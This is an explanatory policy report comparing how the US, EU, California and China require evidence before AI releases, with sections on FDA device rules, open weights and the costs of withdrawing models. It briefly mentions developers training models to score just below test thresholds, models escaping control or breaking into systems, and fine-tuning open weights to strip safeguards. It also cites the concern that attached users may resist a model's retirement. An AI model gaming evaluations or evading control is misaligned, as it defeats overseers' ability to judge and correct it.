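Incident databases can record any kind of harm. Balendran and colleagues cite an OECD count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014 and name two other collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. These rely heavily on news stories, so they can show that a harm is possible but are poor evidence of how often it happens. They have no count of users from which to calculate a rate, and journalists stop covering a type of failure once it is no longer new.

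OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since suicidal thoughts are common and some people may turn to a chatbot because they already have them. They would be better evidence about cause if OpenAI published how they change over months of use in the same people, or how they differ between a holdback group and other users.

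### The FDA and generative AI

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software, so it has had to decide sooner than most agencies how to monitor AI. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports that the agency has authorised almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices and argues for repeatedly monitoring their performance at each place that uses them. Most of these devices do one job, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan. Generative AI is harder to test because it accepts open-ended requests. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee discussed how to monitor it after release.

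On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It sorts functions by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling people with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Before release, a developer would test the device's knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, though not always with a new clinical study.

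The paper also asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) calls this the most important idea in it and describes three forms that the monitoring could take:

- The company repeats the tests from before release at intervals and checks that the device still passes.
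- Independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations or outputs.
- The company tracks the device's performance for drift, a gradual decline as the model, the patients or the way people use it changes.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through FDA review, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before release tests only one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use. The first point is hard to dispute for software that changes every few months.

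Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical. She notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. That reluctance is understandable, since companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments after five years. If the monitoring never happens, patients bear the uncertainty that the FDA accepted.

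All three forms of monitoring track the device's outputs, so they would catch a model that began to recommend the wrong dose. But they would miss dependence among patients, or a loss of skill among doctors like the one Budzyń and colleagues suspected in Poland, because the outputs could stay correct throughout.

Many AI-enabled medical devices will also run on a model that another company controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's questions about how a manufacturer should detect when its supplier changes the model. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that manufacturers rerun a fixed test every night. The FDA also proposes letting model developers voluntarily submit confidential descriptions of their models, but a developer whose main business is outside medical devices has little reason to submit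 one.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, counted more than 500 comments on the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices on the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated system could keep useful tools from patients. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the agency's first paper on them in 2019. It adds that the new paper does not settle which health functions count as medical devices. A general chatbot that people consult about their symptoms may remain outside the system.

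Under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, US manufacturers can offer certain digital health devices to Medicare patients without the usual authorisation if they collect data on how patients fare. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the devices must not pose a potential for serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The agency suggests that companies send interim reports on side effects and new risks, for example every six months, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. It plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, which include depression and anxiety.

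Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026, with a programme for people with or at risk of diabetes. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot soon had four participants, including Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. So the company still bears the burden of proof, but can meet it after patients have started using the product.

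Limbic will gather data on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. How useful the data are will depend on whom the company compares these patients with. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list of suggested information does not include a comparison group. People often seek treatment when their depression is at its worst, and many then improve whatever they do. Average scores could therefore improve even if the calls did nothing, and the average could hide a minority whom the calls made worse.

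## Who must show what before an AI model is released today?

In late 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release. China comes closest, because companies there must file generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Elsewhere, developers mostly have to describe their own tests, which cover sudden disasters such as cyberattacks rather than harm that builds up over years.

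| Rules | Who produces the evidence | Who reviews it before release | Who can stop a release | If evidence is missing | Slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Government testers, if the developer gives them access | Federal agencies | The Commerce Department, through export controls | No published rule | Not covered |
| White House Accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | The developer's own staff and board | The developer | Release can go ahead | Not mentioned |
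| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody outside the company | The developer | Release can go ahead, but the state can seek a fine | Not covered |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Nobody has to | The European Commission, normally after release | Release can go ahead, but the Commission can impose a fine | Partly covered |
| China's rules for public services | The company offering the service | The Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration | The service has to wait | Covered in general terms for children |

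### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, which alarmed officials in Washington. A month later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that future models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*.

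The US government had no equivalent of drug approval for AI. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with five developers to examine models before release and had completed 40 evaluations. But it had only about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, Federal News Network reports.

The executive order that the White House drafted that month was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that developers could have chosen whether to submit a model, and that the government would then have had up to 90 days to examine it. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.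 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned President Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system.

On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days.

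Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes this as 30 days before public release. In the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft contained the same wording, even though some officials had publicly called the plan an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. He also said the order did not make clear what would happen if testers found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order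 calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

### Thirty days compared with TSCA's ninety

TSCA's review of new chemicals also started as a short check before sale, but it gives officials much more power.

| | New chemical under TSCA | Frontier model under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | No |
| Length of review | 90 days, which the EPA can extend to 180 | Up to 30 days |
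| What officials receive | A description and any existing test results | Access to the model |
| What they look for | Risks to health and the environment | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Must they reach a finding before release? | Yes, since 2016 | No |

The shorter period matters less than the other differences because officials with access to a model can start testing it at once. A short review also makes better use of a small staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewers would be examining about two models at a time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 90.

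Restoring the 90 days would do little to reveal slow harm to users, because the public has no access to a model during a government review. Even if it did, 90 days of use would reveal 8% of cases in the earlier example of a harm with a mean delay of three years, and 30 days would reveal about 3%. Officials could learn about slow effects only from people who had used earlier models, and the order does not call for developers to provide such data.

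### Is the review really voluntary?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said the restriction was too complex to enforce, so it shut both models down for everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says that Anthropic had already tested the models with officials and, by its own account, been assured that they were safe. Another company then claimed to have found a way around Fable's safeguards. Londoño says the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. Fable came back with new safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

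OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Londoño both conclude that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Two cases in one month are limited evidence, and OpenAI agreed to the request. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight has good reason to wait for approval, regardless of what the order says about licensing.

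These cases also show that a developer can bear the burden of proof without knowing the standard of proof. Once the controls were in place, Anthropic had the burden, because its models stayed unavailable until officials were satisfied, but there was no published standard for what would satisfy them. A drug company knows that it needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works and can plan its trials accordingly, but an AI developer can't design tests to meet a standard that hasn't been published.

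The government finished a detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret later that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

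Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, which is a reason to keep the cyber tests secret but not the legal basis.

Advisers told companies at a meeting on 4 August that the government would not test open-weight models under the framework for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The review therefore leaves out the models that a developer cannot recall.

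### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX), along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
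2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

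Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline and still release a new model in February before its auditor had examined anything.

An auditor of controls also has a narrower job than the FDA, which judges whether the evidence about a drug justifies selling it. The auditor checks whether the company's safety procedures work. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems without being told to. If a company's procedures never look for dependence among users, an auditor could truthfully report that they all work. The list of threats is not exhaustive, though, so a company could add monitoring of users' well-being to its procedures without changing the accord.

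### What California requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of this disclosure compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review from November, describes the approach as a response to a dilemma. Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and relies on public bodies to check their claims.

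The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what results would lead them to act, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and summarizes their risk assessments and the results. They must also report serious safety incidents and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

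SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose framework rules out releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon breaks the law by releasing one. Because its promises are enforceable, a company has a reason to promise less, and the law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. No official has to read the report before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to these duties.

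SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all slow harm. It covers events in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting with little human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The EPA expected its 1989 asbestos ban to prevent 202 deaths over 13 years. If an AI product caused that many deaths over the same period, they would not meet this definition, because they would not come from one incident.

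California's law on companion chatbots does address slow harm. An operator may not run such a chatbot without a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and it must publish that procedure. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. This rule addresses exposure, but no one has to show that three hours is a safe interval or that reminders help.

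According to Ziosi's review, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. The law currently gives officials the developer's summary but no right to test the model themselves, so they would struggle to verify a reassuring report.

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

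These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 18 months before that deadline, so for many older models the extra time is in effect an exemption.

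Most large developers follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. In the report it must:

- describe the model and how it is meant to behave
- explain how it identified, tested for and reduced the systemic risks
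- include reports from independent evaluators, or explain why there are none
- justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, and say what would make that conclusion no longer hold

The last requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that the model is safe enough as well as supply data. A developer that signs the code also promises not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the developer is the first to judge its own argument. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and in some cases a developer can submit an interim version at release and the full one up to 15 working days later. Even REACH gives officials three weeks to check that a chemical dossier is complete before production starts.

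If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has to justify such a measure, so the burden of proof shifts to the authorities, much as it does between registration and restriction under REACH.

The code partly covers slow harms. Developers that follow it must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists risks to public mental health as an example. To decide whether a risk is systemic, developers consider whether the harm would be hard to reverse, which could bring in some slow harms, but also whether it could happen quickly.

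A developer could still reasonably leave out dependence on chatbots. The Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a chatbot makes people lonely because it is always available, a much weaker model could do the same, so the harm would fall outside that definition however many people it affected.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit some slow harms better. Before selling a program that ranks job applicants, a company will have to show that it has managed the risks, examined its data for bias and made human oversight possible. For most high-risk uses, the company will check this itself and sign a declaration, without a regulator's approval. These rules are still the part of the Act most likely to catch the slight bias in Bogen's hiring program.

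An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the EU currently requires developers of the largest models to provide evidence about rare catastrophes, but does not yet require evidence about small, repeated errors in hiring.

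### Filing before launch in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that produce text, images and other content for the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The rules do not cover research or internal tools that the public cannot use.

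The company produces the evidence, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online content, reviews it through its local and national offices. Although the process is called filing, a company cannot properly launch its service until the filing is complete, so missing evidence counts against the company.

The government's technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), followed by a national standard in November 2025, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them to test the service, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

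US and EU developers have no pass marks like these. The marks set out what a company must show, and they penalise a model that avoids unacceptable answers by refusing everything. But a service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, so the test can detect only common failures. The list of risks also reflects the state's priorities. It includes discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers, but the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Pre-market approval can therefore be strict about political speech and provide little evidence of whether the product harms its users.

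The 2023 rules address one slow harm by requiring companies to take effective measures to keep children from relying too much on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. But the assessment examines answers one at a time, so it cannot detect such dependence.

In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. Under the draft, companies would have to watch for dependence, intervene when users showed signs of it, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to carry out a security assessment at launch and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds are based on the number of users rather than training computation. The second assessment could use evidence from real users that was not available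 at launch.

### A lawsuit and a proposal

No US regulator has clear authority to block further development of the most advanced AI models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block it. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

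The people suing have the burden of proof in such a case. They must also show that they are entitled to sue, and under California's unfair competition law a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups that challenged the 2024 asbestos ban in federal court failed to meet a similar requirement. The leaders' warnings make it harder for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe, but the warnings are not evidence that a particular model has harmed anyone or soon will.

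The suit could matter even if it fails to stop anything, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents during a lawsuit. Robert Bilott obtained DuPont's records on PFAS this way. If AI developers have studied their products' effects on users and kept the results private, a lawsuit may reveal them sooner than any of the disclosure rules above.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a way to put the burden of proof on developers. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If companies kept to such an agreement, missing evidence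 would delay the next model, as it delays a drug. But someone would have to decide what counts as adequate, and if developers judged one another's safeguards, they would all have an interest in raising the limits.

The limits would also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push developers towards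 reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error, because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

A limit on a model's ability would miss slow harm from a weak but popular chatbot, even if ability could be measured perfectly. The AI Act's compute threshold has the same gap.

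## What follows when a release cannot be undone?

Regulators can correct a mistaken release if withdrawing the product ends the harm. Whether withdrawing an AI model ends the harm depends on who holds copies of it, who has come to rely on it and what it has already changed.

| Case | What the developer can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that users can easily replace | Switch it off for everyone | Little, as with the flattering GPT-4o update |
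| An open-weight model that others have copied | Stop offering downloads and warn people | Every existing copy |
| A model that people or firms depend on | Switch it off, if it is hosted | Harm from the withdrawal itself |
| A model that has had lasting effects | Switch it off, if it is hosted | The effects, such as a lost skill or a department that a company has closed |

One model can fit several rows. Whether exposure can be stopped is also a separate question from whether the harm can be undone. An open-weight model that gives bad recipes cannot be recalled, but it does no lasting damage. A company could switch off a hosted chatbot, but a teenager who had relied on it might already have missed years of practice at making friends.

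### How REACH treats chemicals that stay

For most hazardous chemicals, REACH lets a company compare people's exposure with a level the company considers safe. REACH does not accept this comparison for chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things.

ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017) classes a chemical as very persistent if half of it takes more than 60 days to break down in water, or more than 180 days in soil or sediment. A chemical is very bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic organisms is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. A chemical that meets both criteria gets the stricter treatment even if no experiment has shown it to be toxic. Chemicals that accumulate somewhat less get the same treatment if there is evidence that they are toxic.

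ECHA's *PBT/vPvB assessment* (2017), a draft of more detailed guidance, gives the reasons. Stopping emissions may not lower the concentration in the environment, and harm may appear late and far from the source, so scientists cannot reliably set a safe concentration. The company therefore has to minimise emissions throughout the chemical's life rather than stay below a limit. If the chemical also needs authorisation, showing that the risk is under control is not enough to get it. Even with authorisation, the company must reduce exposure "to as low a level as is technically and practically possible", according to the article reproduced in REACH Online's *Granting of authorisations*.

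These rules apply even when exposure would be far from permanent. A year after emissions stop, only about 1.5% of a chemical with a 60-day half-life would remain in water, compared with all of a PFAS that never breaks down.

Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, want regulators to treat persistence as a hazard in itself, because it makes exposure longer, higher and more widespread. They point out that West Virginia's guideline for PFOA in drinking water was 150 micrograms per litre in 2002, and that the EPA's limit in 2025 was 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower. Opponents reply that sand and water are persistent too. Scheringer and Cousins accept that persistence matters only in combination with toxicity, but argue that nearly all organic chemicals are toxic at some dose, and that persistence raises doses.

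### How far do open weights resemble them?

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers cannot revoke access to an open-weight model or monitor its use. Even if they stop publishing it, downloaded copies remain, much as PFAS remain in the environment after a factory closes.

Unlike PFAS, which reach people through their drinking water whether they want them or not, a saved copy of a model affects nobody until someone runs it. Most people also switch to better models as they appear, so exposure to an old model may fall even though copies of it remain. This decline does little to reduce the risk of misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy.

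Models can also change in ways that molecules cannot. People can copy them without limit, and many have fine-tuned open-weight models to disable their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as engineers fix those flaws, but more dangerous if someone connects it to better tools.

The comparison with persistent chemicals fits misuse and hidden defects better than it fits loneliness or dependence. If evidence showed that a companion chatbot built on open weights was harming its users, a regulator could still act against the company running the service. Only people who ran the model on their own computers would be beyond the regulator's reach.

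Unlike the permanence of pollution, the permanence of open weights is also useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds of benefit: outsiders can scrutinise a model, researchers can work on it, more people can use and adapt it, and power is less concentrated in a few companies and countries. To study delayed harm, researchers could test the same model again ten years later, whatever its developer had done in the meantime, and users would not have to fear losing it.

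Supporters of open release add that regulators should consider only marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights protects nobody. Open-weight models have generally been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so an open release rarely introduces a new ability. The same paper says it is unclear how much extra risk open weights pose.

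Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but it can mislead in two ways. First, small increases add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of 14 releases raised the risk by 5% compared with what was available before it, each would look minor, but together they would almost double the risk. Every irreversible release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Second, two models with the same abilities can pose different risks. The developer of a closed model can block an abusive user or repair a fault, so an open model can add risk even if a closed model with the same abilities already exists.

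### When withdrawal itself hurts

Companion apps provided early evidence that people can suffer when a company changes or withdraws a model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises two cases. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described the change as the death of their companion. When Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, and others grieved as they would for a person.

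Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, although ChatGPT was not designed mainly as a companion. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) records similar reactions in Japanese. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

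OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People wrote about their relationship with GPT-4o, but also about whether its successors could do the same job and whether OpenAI had treated them fairly. Wu concludes that for people who used the old model, a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement.

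*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was worse. The posts about work suggest that some users had practical reasons too. The paper also cites a researcher who considers the attachment a safety concern, because a model that responds well to emotions may lead its users to oppose its retirement. Users could then defend a product that was harming them.

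None of this shows how many people were harmed by withdrawal, or for how long. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. By the end, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although that could be hundreds of thousands of people. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the people who became slightly less lonely without AI had volunteered to stop and knew they could go back after two weeks.

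Doctors reduce the dose of some medicines gradually because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. AI companies could likewise give longer notice before withdrawing a model, or run the old and new models side by side for several months, unless the old one was too dangerous to leave running. Regulators face a harder problem, because a company can cite its customers' dependence on a product as a reason to keep selling it. Under the original TSCA, manufacturers built supply chains around untested chemicals, which made the chemicals costly to remove. If an AI regulator waits for better evidence, withdrawing a model may similarly hurt more people than it would have a few years earlier.

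### What it is worth to be able to stop

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information may arrive later. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

Suppose people could use a new product for two periods, and each period of use brings benefits worth 10. There is a 20% chance that the product is harmful, in which case each period of use also does harm worth 60. On average, a period of use is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. If people use the product in the first period, they learn at the end of that period whether it is harmful.

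| Decision | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it irreversibly | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Release it, and withdraw it if it is harmful | −2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 6 |
| Wait, if the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, nobody learns anything during the first period, so releasing the product still looks like a bad bet in the second.

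Being able to withdraw the product turns an expected loss of 4 into a gain of 6. If the release is irreversible, waiting is better whether or not people learn in the meantime if the product is harmful. If it is reversible, waiting is better only when people can learn this without releasing the product, such as from laboratory tests.

The example assumes that withdrawal causes no damage and ends all the harm. If withdrawing a harmful product caused damage of 30, for instance to people who depended on it, the average damage would be 0.2 × 30 = 6, enough to cancel the whole gain from a reversible release. The same would happen if harm of 30 continued in the second period after people had stopped using the product. A developer's ability to switch off a hosted model is therefore much less valuable if people depend on the model or its effects last.

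An irreversible release can still be worthwhile. If the chance of harm were 10% instead of 20%, each period of use would be worth 4 on average, so an irreversible release would be worth 8 over two periods. Waiting would be better, at 9, if we would learn whether the model is harmful without using it, but worse, at 4, if only use could reveal this.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

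In their model, society learns about the danger by waiting. Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if it does, an average wait of 20 years. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not abandon it after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Adoption would reach every sector in about 40 years if the new technology's annual growth rate were 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and in almost 60 years if it were 1.8 points higher.

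Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, which seems counterintuitive. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only when the possible damage is large. When the damage is smaller than the value of what a sector produces with the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

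In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A government could tax its use, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that adoption may be irreversible in schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

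The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, since nobody knows the right inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that society learns about harms just as quickly however few people use the technology. If harm shows only in real use, slow adoption also delays its discovery. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 8 if society can discover the harm without using the technology, and nothing if it can't.

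When adoption is reversible, Gans finds that learning through use is a reason to speed up. When it is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on how dangerous the technology looks at the start. A regulator that would otherwise have allowed full release should begin more cautiously, while one that would have refused may do better by allowing limited use. Gans also doubts that laboratory tests can detect harms well when those harms depend on human behaviour. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, but note that it might also increase the risks.

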